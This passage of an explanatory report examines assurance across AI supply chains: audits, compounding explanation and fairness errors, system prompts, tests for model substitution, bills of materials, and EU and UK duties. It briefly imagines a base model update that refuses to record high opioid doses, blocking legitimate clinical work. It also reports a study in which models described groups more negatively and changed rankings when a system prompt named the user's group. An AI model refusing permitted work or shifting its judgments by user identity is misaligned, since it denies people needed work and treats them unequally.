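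Some evidence supports this reply. Duflo and colleagues found signs that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, and they think reputation works better in markets with a few large firms. But Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification for false reports, and many still filed them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had one of the best-known names in accounting, and Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Reputation is a weak safeguard if nobody is likely to discover a false report.

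In March 2026, a dispute began over whether some security certificates were based on real checks. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous online article, accused the startup Delve, which sells software that automates compliance work, of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says the accusations concerned SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for information security. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included both. According to Development Corporate, the investigation found identical boilerplate in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

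Delve denies the accusations. It says it provides only a platform, independent accredited auditors issue the reports, and its automatically generated evidence is a starting point for customers to edit. *"SOC 2 in Two Weeks" Sounded Great*, by the compliance vendor Privaxi, describes the dispute as unresolved. Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors often use templates. Conclusions written before anyone had tested the controls would be much more serious. An overseer could investigate by randomly sampling the reports and asking the audit firms for their working papers. Customers usually see only the finished report, yet IANS warns that they may face liability if the certificates are flawed.

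## Why checks on single components do not add up

Even an honest, well-paid auditor reports only on the firm that gave it access. A hospital might collect four favourable reports on its transcription app, showing that the base model passed its safety tests, the cloud host keeps data secure, the two hospitals that supplied patient records did so lawfully, and the app maker follows its own procedures. Even if all four reports are accurate, the app could still get doses wrong, because no assessor checked how the parts work together.

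### A supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues model an AI supply chain as a directed graph. Each node is a component, which they limit to models and datasets, and an arrow from one node to another means someone used the first to make the second. In the hospital app, an arrow runs from a collection of web text to the base model. Three more arrows run to the fine-tuned model, one from the base model and one from each of the two hospitals' records. Those three components are the fine-tuned model's parents, and the web text is a more distant ancestor. Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to define four problems, each of which can make separate checks inadequate.

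One problem is that the effects of AI components blend when the components are combined. Different combinations of data and training can produce models that behave in the same way, so nobody can reliably trace a behaviour back to its source. Suppose the app leaves penicillin allergies out of its summaries. The base model may tend to drop repeated facts, or doctors at one of the two hospitals may have recorded allergies on a separate form. The app maker could test the second explanation by retraining without that hospital's records and comparing the results, but it can't retrain the base model to test the first.

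Parts can also interact in ways the app maker may not notice, because it knows its own suppliers but perhaps not theirs. Suppose a hospital once posted sample letters online and the base model was trained on them. If the app maker tests the app on the same letters, it may score better than it would on letters outside the training data, even though no firm did anything improper.

A hidden connection can weaken a safeguard too. Suppose one draft summary in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, and the hospital buys an AI checker from a second vendor, whose tests showed that it caught 90% of wrong doses. The hospital would expect one wrong dose in 10,000 summaries to get through. But if the app and the checker use the same base model, the checker may miss the errors that the app tends to make. If it catches only 40% of them, six in 10,000 will get through.

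Hopkins and colleagues call the next problem dispersed control. An upstream firm can make a change that nobody downstream can reverse, whereas two teams inside one company could settle the matter between them. For example, a new version of the base model might refuse to write down high doses of opioids. The app maker can reword its instructions or fine-tune the model again, but if the refusals continue, it has to find another supplier.

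Finally, the graph can contain loops. The app's summaries go into patient records, and the app maker may train the next version on those records. Suppose every version leaves out one allergy in 100 through its own mistakes, and also reproduces 90% of the omission rate in its training data. Over many versions, the rate would climb towards 10 in 100, but a test of the first version would show only 1 in 100. If each version reproduced only half the omission rate in its training data, the rate would level off at 2 in 100. Mixing in records that doctors wrote themselves would also weaken the loop.

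### Explanations lose accuracy along the chain

In the first of two case studies, Hopkins and colleagues examine what happens when firms pass information to one another. Their example is a hiring tool that relies on other vendors' software to read CVs, extract the text and predict each candidate's quality. If the law requires an explanation for each rejection, the tool's developer has to combine its suppliers' explanations with its own, because it can examine its own model but not theirs.

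Each explanation estimates how much a small change in a model's input would change its output, and the developer multiplies these estimates together. If another year of experience adds 2 points to the quality score, and each of those points adds 3 to the hiring score, the extra year adds 6 points to the hiring score. Errors multiply too, so if four firms each overstate their model's effect by 20%, the combined estimate is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, times the true effect.

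Firms won't usually all err in the same direction, so the formal result covers random errors that average zero. For a single line of *d* models, the average squared error obeys

final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × first error + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

The first error is the one in the explanation from the firm furthest upstream. C₃ is larger if the models react strongly to their inputs or the firms estimate their explanations poorly, and C₄ covers the new error that each firm adds. If C₃ is 2 and the other two quantities are 1, the limit is 1 for a single model and 3, 7 and 15 for chains of two, three and four models. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the error can reach the limit. The growth is exponential, as they describe it, only if C₃ is above 1. If C₃ is 0.5 and the other two quantities are still 1, the limit stays below 2 however long the chain becomes.

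Another experiment used small neural networks in branching chains, where each model used the outputs of several others. The chain's length and the number of suppliers per model varied. Each of 50 trials used 100 made-up individuals with 12 characteristics, and every decision was explained twice, once with access to the whole system and once by combining the separate explanations.

The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer or wider, and the median and 90th percentile of the squared difference between them rose. A rejected applicant would consistently have to change more to get a different decision by following the combined explanation than by following the other one, so an applicant who trusted it would waste effort.

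The experiment used invented data and only 50 or 100 samples to estimate each explanation. Firms can take hundreds or thousands, which should make the errors smaller, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who require explanations should limit how long and wide the chain can be, or demand more accurate explanations from every supplier as the chain grows. A downstream developer could instead query the upstream models itself, but this might multiply its costs a hundredfold or more.

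### Fairness choices upstream

The second case study tests whether a fair base model leads to fair products. The researchers used photographs of land birds and water birds, with the background standing in for a sensitive trait such as race. Water birds on water made up 40% of the pictures, and the other three combinations of bird and background made up 20% each. A model could therefore classify a bird partly by its background.

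They trained base models to name the type of bird, with a penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently. The penalty enforced one of three definitions of fairness: equal rates of positive answers, equal false-positive rates, or equal true- and false-positive rates. Its strength ranged from zero to 25.6. They then fine-tuned the last layer of each base model on new pictures, with a second fairness penalty varied in the same way. They repeated the base training with 20 random starting points and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

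The stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost for a given level of fairness. The fairness definition used upstream affected this trade-off more than the one used downstream. Using the same definition at both stages brought no consistent benefit.

A theorem suggests why. Hopkins and colleagues treat fine-tuning as choosing a new set of weights, *r*, for features that the base model has already learned. Suppose the base model's developer made its output nearly independent of a patient's age. The app maker wants age to count, because it affects doses, but wants the output to be independent of accent. The theorem says that

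(ε_v ÷ ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆.

Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the base model and the app depend on age, η_v measures how much the app depends on accent, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the weights. To bring age back, the app maker has to raise ε_v, which calls for larger weights, but keeping accent out means making η_v small, which calls for smaller ones. The app maker can undo the upstream choice, but this makes it harder to keep accent out. It still has some freedom, because C₅ and C₆ depend on the relative sizes of the weights, which it also chooses. The theorem therefore shows only that the two goals tend to conflict, and the experiment is better evidence that the conflict matters.

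That evidence comes from bird pictures and from fine-tuning a single layer. An app maker that retrained the whole model could change the features themselves and might avoid some of the downside. Hopkins and colleagues also warn that their result does not justify ignoring fairness upstream, since ignoring it is also a choice with downstream effects. A certificate that the base model is fair gives the hospital little evidence about whether the app is fair.

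### Two fair filters, one unfair process

Bias can also build up even when every vendor passes its own audit. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply for jobs at a company that screens them with two vendors' tools. Each tool has an impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) of 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
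|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 680 of 2,000 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Second tool | 400 of 800 (50%) | 289 of 680 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 289 of 2,000 (14.45%) | 0.72 |

The process as a whole fails. With three such tools, the ratio would be 0.61. Each of the three would need a ratio of about 0.93 for the whole process to reach 0.8.

The multiplication works only if the second tool's ratio holds among people who have already passed the first. Vendors usually test their tools on some other group, so the separate ratios may be almost useless for predicting the combined one. For example, two tools might each pass 50 of the same 100 men and 50 of the same 100 women, a perfect ratio of 1. One tool selects for long experience and the other for recent training. If 40 of the men have both but only 20 of the women do, the two tools together pass twice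 as many men as women. The second tool could also offset the first one's bias, so a failed audit of one tool doesn't prove that the whole process is unfair.

Computer scientists study this problem as fairness under composition. The practical remedy is for the employer to count applicants from the first stage to the last, which neither vendor can do alone.

### The accountability horizon

A firm could allow for some of these effects if it knew what its suppliers were doing. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit to how far along the chain a firm can see the "accountability horizon". They say firms may have little understanding of others "even one or two steps removed". Software now often consists of services that other companies run on their own computers, and those companies and the flows of data between them keep changing.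 A university that buys exam-monitoring software, for example, may not know that the vendor has repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

A small survey suggests that the problem is common. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of surveyed workshop participants had only limited or partial sight of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, and people who attend a workshop on supply chain security may be unusually aware of the gaps.

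*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. No supplier could disclose such risks in advance, though more disclosure would help if suppliers are keeping quiet about risks they know of.

### Instructions that other firms cannot see

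One example is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a language model receives before the user's message and that normally takes priority over it. The base model's developer can write one, and firms further down the chain can add their own, but each firm generally sees only its own text. In the hospital app, the cloud host might add an instruction to keep answers short, while the app maker's prompt tells the model to list every medicine. Either instruction might work well alone, but together they could make the model drop a medicine from a long list. The app maker would see the omission but not the cloud host's instruction, which helped cause it.

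*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such text can matter. The researchers told six commercial models from 2024, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a disability. They then asked the model to describe each of the 50 groups in 200 words, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers calculated the difference between the most and least negative scores across the user groups.

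In five of the six models, the average gap was wider when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in a user message. This difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.335) and practically zero for GPT-4o mini (−0.003). Each developer's larger model showed a greater difference than its smaller one. Claude described centrists as lacking courage and conviction when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but gave a neutral account when the user said the same thing in a message.

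The researchers also gave the models 40 scenarios in which they had to rank four cases for help, such as patients who needed an organ transplant. Naming the user's group changed the rankings, even though it had no bearing on who should come first. For five of the models, the rankings changed more when the user's group was named in the system prompt.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message only stated the identity, so the extra instruction may explain some of the difference. Neumann and colleagues also didn't test prompts from several firms stacked together. Even so, the model's tone and decisions both changed in response to an instruction that the user never sees. An auditor who tests the base model without the system prompts used in deployment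 is therefore testing a different system from the one customers use.

### Checking which model a host serves

A host might also run a different model from the one it names, since it could save money by using a smaller model when the app maker pays for a large one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out what a good test for this should do: rarely accuse an honest host, rarely miss a substitution, and keep working when the host tries to evade it. For instance, a dishonest host might recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

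One way to check whether a host is serving the genuine model is to send the same question many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. Suppose that, when asked to name a fruit, the genuine model says "apple" 70% of the time and a cheaper one says it 50% of the time. With about 90 answers from each source, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a complete switch. But if the host uses the cheaper model for only one request in ten, its share of "apple" answers falls only to 68%, and the tester needs about 8,400 answers from each source for the same chance of detection. A real test would combine many questions and need fewer answers to each, but partial substitution would still be much harder to detect than a complete switch.

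A difference doesn't prove cheating either, because honest hosts use different settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and may add repetition penalties or a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that tries to allow for this. The tester calculates how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, compared with that model's typical answers at a given temperature. Changing the settings shifts the whole batch's scores together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at every temperature. The tester looks for these outliers.

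If the host substitutes another model for 10% of 200 requests, about 20 answers will come from the substitute, and no single answer would reveal the substitution. *API-TAIL* reports that other tests had no power to detect substitution on this scale once they also had to accept the same honest settings.

The tester must be able to calculate the named model's probabilities, which is easiest when its developer has published the weights. Customers of closed models usually see only the finished text. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many checks need access that customers of hosted models don't have, and that checks of style or output alone are often easy to defeat. It proposes using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display. As its title indicates, the method also needs an auditor's help.

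In the app maker's safety case, the reviewer could not rule out an unannounced change to the base model. Regular tests of this kind would reduce that doubt, especially about a complete switch to another model, but wouldn't remove it. They also can't show that the right model works well in the app.

### How many products share the same suppliers

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture so far of who depends on whom. It uses a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blog posts about 36 large model providers, found through automated searches. The data cover about 9,700 organisations from November 2022 to October 2026, or 4,520 excluding those that rarely appear.

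The best-connected 10% of companies hold 80% of the ties. The table's last column shows how many equally connected companies would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the map | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All company ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
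| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

Google, Amazon and Nvidia each supply more than 1,000 organisations on the map, directly or through one intermediary. A fault at one of them could therefore affect many products whose makers have no contract with it.

The search method probably exaggerates this concentration, because it started from large model providers and found the most about them. The map also relies on public documents, mainly in English, and leaves out private deals. It doesn't weight relationships by value, so a minor partnership can count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration. When they checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail they examined, one had the wrong status, and they could not fully check the other four.

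The paper concludes that concentration is rising, and two of its measures support this, including the share of ties held by the top 10%. But it also reports a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, which by the paper's own definition means that ties are more evenly spread. The map is strong evidence that a few suppliers matter to a great many products, and weaker evidence of a trend. A hospital couldn't use it to trace one particular app, because most small suppliers and private contracts are missing.

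### When one check can serve many products

Shared suppliers can also make assurance cheaper and more thorough. Hopkins and colleagues see supply chains as a sign of a healthy industry because they let firms specialise and cut costs. An AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer might cost $1 million or more, which few app makers could afford, but if 1,000 products use the developer's models, a $1 million audit costs $1,000 per product. The auditor can also investigate more deeply than 1,000 separate customers could, and when the developer fixes a fault, every product that takes the new version benefits.

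Whether a finding about the base model still holds for a product depends on what was found and on what other firms have done since.

| Finding about the base model | Does it hold for the hospital app? | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The file of weights contains no malicious code | Yes, if the app maker uses the identical file | That the file's cryptographic fingerprint matches |
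| The training data left out a certain set of patient records | Only for the base model's own training | Whether the fine-tuning data includes those records |
| The model resists attempts to extract personal details | Not reliably, because fine-tuning adds new details and can weaken safeguards | The same attacks on the finished app |
| Error rates are equal across accents | Not reliably, because fine-tuning and clinic conditions can change them | Recordings from the hospital's own clinics |

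A shared check is therefore most useful for properties that later firms can't alter, or can alter only in detectable ways. The product must use the version that the auditor examined, in conditions the audit covered. The check must also cover whatever the component depends on. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recount that in 2022 attackers published a malicious package that imitated a part of PyTorch, a widely used set of AI tools, and stole data from users' systems. An auditor who read only PyTorch's own code would have missed the malicious package.

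An audit of the base model cannot establish how often a clinical note-taking app puts a wrong dose in the patient record, because the rate also depends on the microphones, the prompts, the fine-tuning and the doctors. An app maker whose supplier has been well audited can skip some tests of the model and spend the money on testing the whole app in a working clinic.

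## Who should supply the evidence and carry the duties

The app maker can skip some tests of the base model only if someone gives it the results of earlier tests. The model's developer may not know that anyone uses its model to summarise medical appointments, and the hospital that buys the app has no contract with that developer. Lawmakers and buyers therefore have to decide which firm must produce evidence, who may see it, and who answers for the product if the evidence is wrong.

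### Upstream, downstream or shared

The best argument for placing duties upstream is that the developer of a base model can fix a fault once for every product built on it. If the model occasionally drops a decimal point, so that 2.5 milligrams becomes 25, and the developer doesn't fix it, each app maker has to notice the fault and work around it, and some won't. The developer also knows what went into the training data and can retrain the model, which its customers usually can't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that the firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers.

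The argument for downstream duties is that the harm from an error depends on how the model is used. A lost decimal point is a nuisance in an app that summarises football matches, but it could kill a patient if it changes a dose in a medical summary. The maker of the medical app chose that use and earns money from it. It can add a check that flags unusual doses, and the hospital can have a doctor read every summary. A developer that had to guarantee its model for every use would need to foresee uses it has never heard of, or forbid the risky ones. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers might keep their products out of high-risk fields such as medical treatment if their duties to share information seem uncertain or excessive. This is a prediction, and the project behind the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and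 Microsoft, which might prefer lighter duties.

Supporters of shared duties reply that it is fair to hold a firm responsible for a risk only if the firm knows about the risk and can do something about it. The developer knows how the model tends to fail and the hospital knows how it is used, but neither knows both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, proposes keeping the main responsibility with the regulated user and giving the other firms duties that match their contribution to the risk, their knowledge and their ability to prevent harm.

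When firms share duties, each may assume that another has done the work, so tasks can easily be missed. The shared approach is still the most convincing of the three, provided that one named firm is responsible for each task. In the case of the lost decimal point, the developer would report and fix the fault, the app maker would test the finished product and answer to the hospital for it, and the hospital would make sure that doctors read the summaries. This works only if the developer's report reaches the app maker.

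### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that describes one model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. Ideally, it gives separate results for different groups of people. Machine-learning researchers proposed the format in 2019. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and human checks around the model. Frontier developers also use the name for the long safety reports they publish with new models.

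The app maker could learn from a good card that the base model struggles with certain accents, and test those first. But the developer usually decides what to include. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. An app maker choosing a model would probably need the limitations and evaluation sections most.

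The largest developers also leave gaps in what they disclose. The Stanford-led 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave them an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and what happened after release. The fall is partly due to changes in some of the index's questions and the addition of new companies.

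Even a complete card may not cover security. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) quotes a government official who said that existing cards "only tell you so much" and don't explain how a developer protected its data against poisoning (deliberate tampering).

### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. If researchers find malicious code in a widely used package, a hospital with these lists can search them to see which of the products it uses contain the package, without asking every supplier. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cyber security agency and its partners updated in 2026, sets out the basic fields of such a list for all software.

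An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued the latest official guidance on it in May 2026, after agreeing on 50 voluntary fields in seven groups.

| Group | Fields | What it could record about the hospital app |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Who wrote it, when and with which tool, plus a digital signature |
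| System | 9 | The route a recording takes from the clinic to the cloud host and back |
| Models | 13 | The base model's version, producer, licence and known weaknesses |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin and sensitivity of the two hospitals' records |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the app |
| Security | 4 | Encryption, access controls and any security certificates |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack, and how often the service is down |

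None of the list's 50 fields is for an error rate, so the hospital couldn't use it to learn how often the app gets doses wrong. The list can link to a model card, which might contain test results.

The author writes the list in a standard format that programs can read, usually SPDX or CycloneDX, and signs it digitally. Anyone can check the signature to confirm who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since. The list should also contain a hash for each model, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file. If someone changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches the file.

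These checks guard against tampering but not mistakes. If the app maker forgets to list a dataset, its signature is still valid. The app maker can't calculate the base model's fingerprint if it reaches the model only through the cloud host. The G7 agencies tell authors in this position to mark the value as unknown. This label is more useful to the hospital than a blank because it shows what to ask the host for.

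The agencies accept that a list alone won't secure a supply chain. Someone has to connect it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities and act on the warnings.

### A template for suppliers and customers

Powell and Oswald's template combines much of this information with the customer's own knowledge. They work at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and designed the template for British security agencies that buy AI from outside firms. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

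The template is a system card with six parts: a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, its supply chain, its performance and security, its ethical risks, and plans for monitoring and review. The customer completes the part on purpose and legal basis by itself, and ideally works with the supplier on matters such as the origin of the data and models. The people who fill in the card should not also judge whether the evidence is good enough.

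Although the hospital is not a security agency, the template would show it where the knowledge about its app lies.

| Firm | Could fill in | Could not fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | Training data, model versions and general test results | The app's purpose or its error rate in clinics |
| Cloud host | Hardware, access controls and the model version it serves | The origin of the base model's training data |
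| Two hospitals that supplied records | How they collected the records and what patients agreed to | Whether the finished model leaks them |
| App maker | Fine-tuning, prompts, safeguards and the results of its dose test | The base model's training data, or instructions added by the host |
| Buying hospital | Legal basis, staff training and how soon doctors sign summaries | How any of the models work inside |

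No single firm could complete the card. If a supplier won't provide its part, Powell and Oswald suggest requiring it in the contract. If that fails, the customer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In its official summary, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, The Alan Turing Institute concedes that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything and that the method needs considerable staff and expertise.

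Powell and Oswald illustrated the template with hypothetical cases and recommended trying it on real systems. Its questions are sensible, but it has no record of catching faults and still needs to be compared with ordinary purchasing checks.

### How accountants deal with suppliers

Accountants faced this problem before AI, because the companies they audit also rely on suppliers. In an inclusive SOC 2 report, the company describes its supplier's relevant controls along with its own, and the auditor tests both. In a carve-out report, the company names the supplier's service but does not describe the supplier's controls. It lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, and the auditor does not test them.

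Suppose the app maker commissions a security report. If the report is inclusive, the auditor also examines the cloud host and checks who there can open patients' recordings. If it is a carve-out report, the auditor leaves out the host's controls, and the hospital learns only that the app maker relies on the host to restrict access. The hospital then needs the host's own SOC 2 report and has to check that it covers the right service, the controls the app maker assumes the host has, and the same period. If the app maker's report runs to December and the host's stops in September, neither report covers the host's controls for the last three months.

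Carve-outs are more common, since a large cloud company has little reason to admit a separate auditor for each of its thousands of customers. If the app maker's report excludes the host and the host's report excludes the base model's developer, the hospital could read both and learn nothing about how the developer controls changes to its model.

Both kinds of report also list controls that the customer must run itself. The hospital might have to close the accounts of staff who leave, and have a doctor check each summary before signing it. If it does neither, the auditor's opinion of the app maker may still be right, but the hospital won't get the protection it expects. AI developers should give customers a similar list, even if they never commission a SOC 2 report, so that customers know which jobs are left to them.

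### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act divides up duties but centres them on the provider of the finished system. The table shows the main duties and their dates as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Firm | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the firms that build on it | Since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
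| Supplier to a high-risk system | Agree in writing what information, access and help it will give the provider | With the rules for that system |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, and monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep logs and report serious incidents | Same as the provider |

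Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the two later dates for stand-alone systems, such as tools for hiring and education, and regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission gained powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, on 2 August 2026.

The hospital app may not count as high-risk if it only transcribes and summarises visits. If the app maker adds a feature that recommends doses, the app will probably become a medical device that needs an outside check before sale, and the high-risk rules will then apply from August 2028.

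The developer of the base model must give the app maker enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, including its intended tasks, architecture, licence, maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. The Act's list of minimum contents doesn't include test results, so a developer could provide everything on it and still leave the app maker to discover the lost decimal points. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

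A firm that changes a general-purpose model can become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual sign is that the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training the base model took 10²⁵ operations, the app maker's change would have to take more than 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on two hospitals' records might take 10²⁰, about 1/33,000 of that threshold. A firm that does become a provider this way has duties only for its own change, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines.

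A firm can become the provider of a high-risk system much more easily, by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider even though it hasn't changed the chatbot. It is less clear whether the company becomes the provider if its personnel staff rank applicants themselves but ask the chatbot to summarise the applicants' CVs.

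The required written agreement may also leave out the firm with the most knowledge. Schnurr points out that an app maker that reaches a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms. These would help small firms ask for the right things but wouldn't give them a contract with the developer.

Developers also have a reason to rule out high-risk uses. Under draft guidance summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a company selling access to a general system must exclude such uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts, or take on the high-risk duties itself. A developer could therefore avoid those duties by excluding medical uses. An app maker that wanted to recommend doses would then have to find another model or persuade the developer to change its terms.

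### The UK's division by role

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers only security, but it divides the work more finely than the AI Act does. Its main roles are developers, who create or adapt models and systems; system operators, who deploy them; and data custodians, who control the data. One firm can have several roles. The app maker is a developer because it fine-tunes the model, the buying hospital is a system operator, and the hospitals that supplied the records are data custodians.

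The code marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A firm that follows the code must meet the requirements but can choose not to adopt the recommendations.

| Task | Who does it | Status in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Publish fingerprints so that others can verify a model's components | Developer | Requirement |
| Tell operators about security threats it cannot fix | Developer | Requirement |
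| Share documentation and test findings with operators | Developer | Recommendation |
| Let operators try a changed model in advance | Developer | Recommendation |
| Rerun evaluations on released models before using them | Developer and operator | Requirement |
| Tell users before updating a model | Operator | Requirement |

The hospital must therefore test a model even if the developer hasn't shared its findings. Independent retesting guards against careless or dishonest suppliers, but it would be less wasteful to require developers to share their findings. Each hospital would then repeat a sample of the developer's tests and test whatever depends on its own clinics.

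A firm that only resells other companies' models will probably fall outside the code, even though it may decide which version its customers get. The UK government wrote the code as the basis for an international standard, and the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification on the subject in April 2025.

### What supply contracts provide

Where the law doesn't require a supplier to share evidence, the customer has to negotiate for it. A law enforcement lawyer told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king". Powell and Oswald recommend clauses that allow audits and spot checks, and that require suppliers to provide evidence of where data came from and to report and fix faults. Suppliers should also keep a dated copy of the system when it causes harm, so that investigators can examine the version that failed. The City of Amsterdam and the EU have both published model clauses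 for public buyers.

There is little systematic evidence of how often suppliers agree to these recommendations, because negotiated contracts are usually confidential. Standard terms for online software tend to favour the supplier. They commonly cap its liability at roughly a year's fees, offer the customer an existing audit report instead of a right to inspect, and let the supplier change the service.

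Such caps can leave the cost with a firm that didn't cause the fault. Suppose the hospital pays €40,000 a year for the app, and €5,000 of the app maker's yearly model fees are for that hospital's use. A lost decimal point harms a patient, and the hospital pays €900,000 in compensation. With caps of one year's fees, the hospital could recover at most €40,000 from the app maker, which could recover only its own year's fees from the cloud host. The developer that caused the fault might pay nothing, so the contracts would give it little reason to prevent another. Some countries' laws limit these caps, and a large buyer may negotiate a higher one.

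Customers can also change vendors. In the survey by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of participants said their organisations had done so over trust or compliance, though that is only about five people out of 18. Switching is also difficult for an app maker that has fine-tuned one company's model, because it would have to repeat much of its work.

### When an upstream model changes

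If the cloud host replaces the base model with a newer version, some of the evidence in the app's safety case will no longer apply, even if the app maker fine-tunes the new model in the same way as before.

| Earlier evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| No errors in 3,000 dose recordings | The app maker must repeat the test |
| Failed attempts to extract patients' details | Testers must attack the new version |
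| Doctors' success at catching planted errors | It still applies if the new model makes similar mistakes |
| An auditor's sample of past updates | It is still valid, and is a reason to expect that staff will repeat the dose test |
| The signed bill of materials | The app maker must issue a new list |

The trial with doctors is the easiest to overlook. A newer model might make fewer mistakes but phrase them more convincingly. If wrong doses fall from one draft in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but doctors catch 70% of them instead of 90%, the rate of wrong doses reaching patient records rises from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 drafts.

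Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider that plans for regular retraining can avoid repeating the assessment each time, which is reasonable if the plan also sets limits, such as a maximum error rate. A plan broad enough to allow any new base model would make the assessment almost meaningless.

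EU product guidance also lets manufacturers skip tests of aspects that a change doesn't affect. An engineer can identify those aspects when a machine gets a new handle, but when an app gets a new language model, the app maker can't safely assume that any behaviour is unaffected until it has tested some of the app's behaviour.

Updating one program can cause problems in another that has not changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one company's software estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another's uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. Suppose the second program sets sensitive alarms for anyone with a risk above 20%. The first company improves its software, and the typical score for one group of elderly patients falls from 24% to 18%. The new scores are more accurate, but these patients now have less sensitive alarms even though they are no healthier.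 It may be that neither company has made a substantial modification. The hospital connected the two programs, so it is best placed to retest them together, but it can do so only if the first company announces the update.

Buyers can reduce these problems by asking suppliers to keep the old version available for a fixed period, at least as long as the slowest test the buyer needs to repeat. If a new trial with doctors takes six weeks, 30 days' notice isn't enough. Urgent security fixes are an exception, because the old version may be more dangerous than an untested new one. After such a fix, the hospital could have a second person check every dose until the tests are complete.

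### Agents that choose their own suppliers

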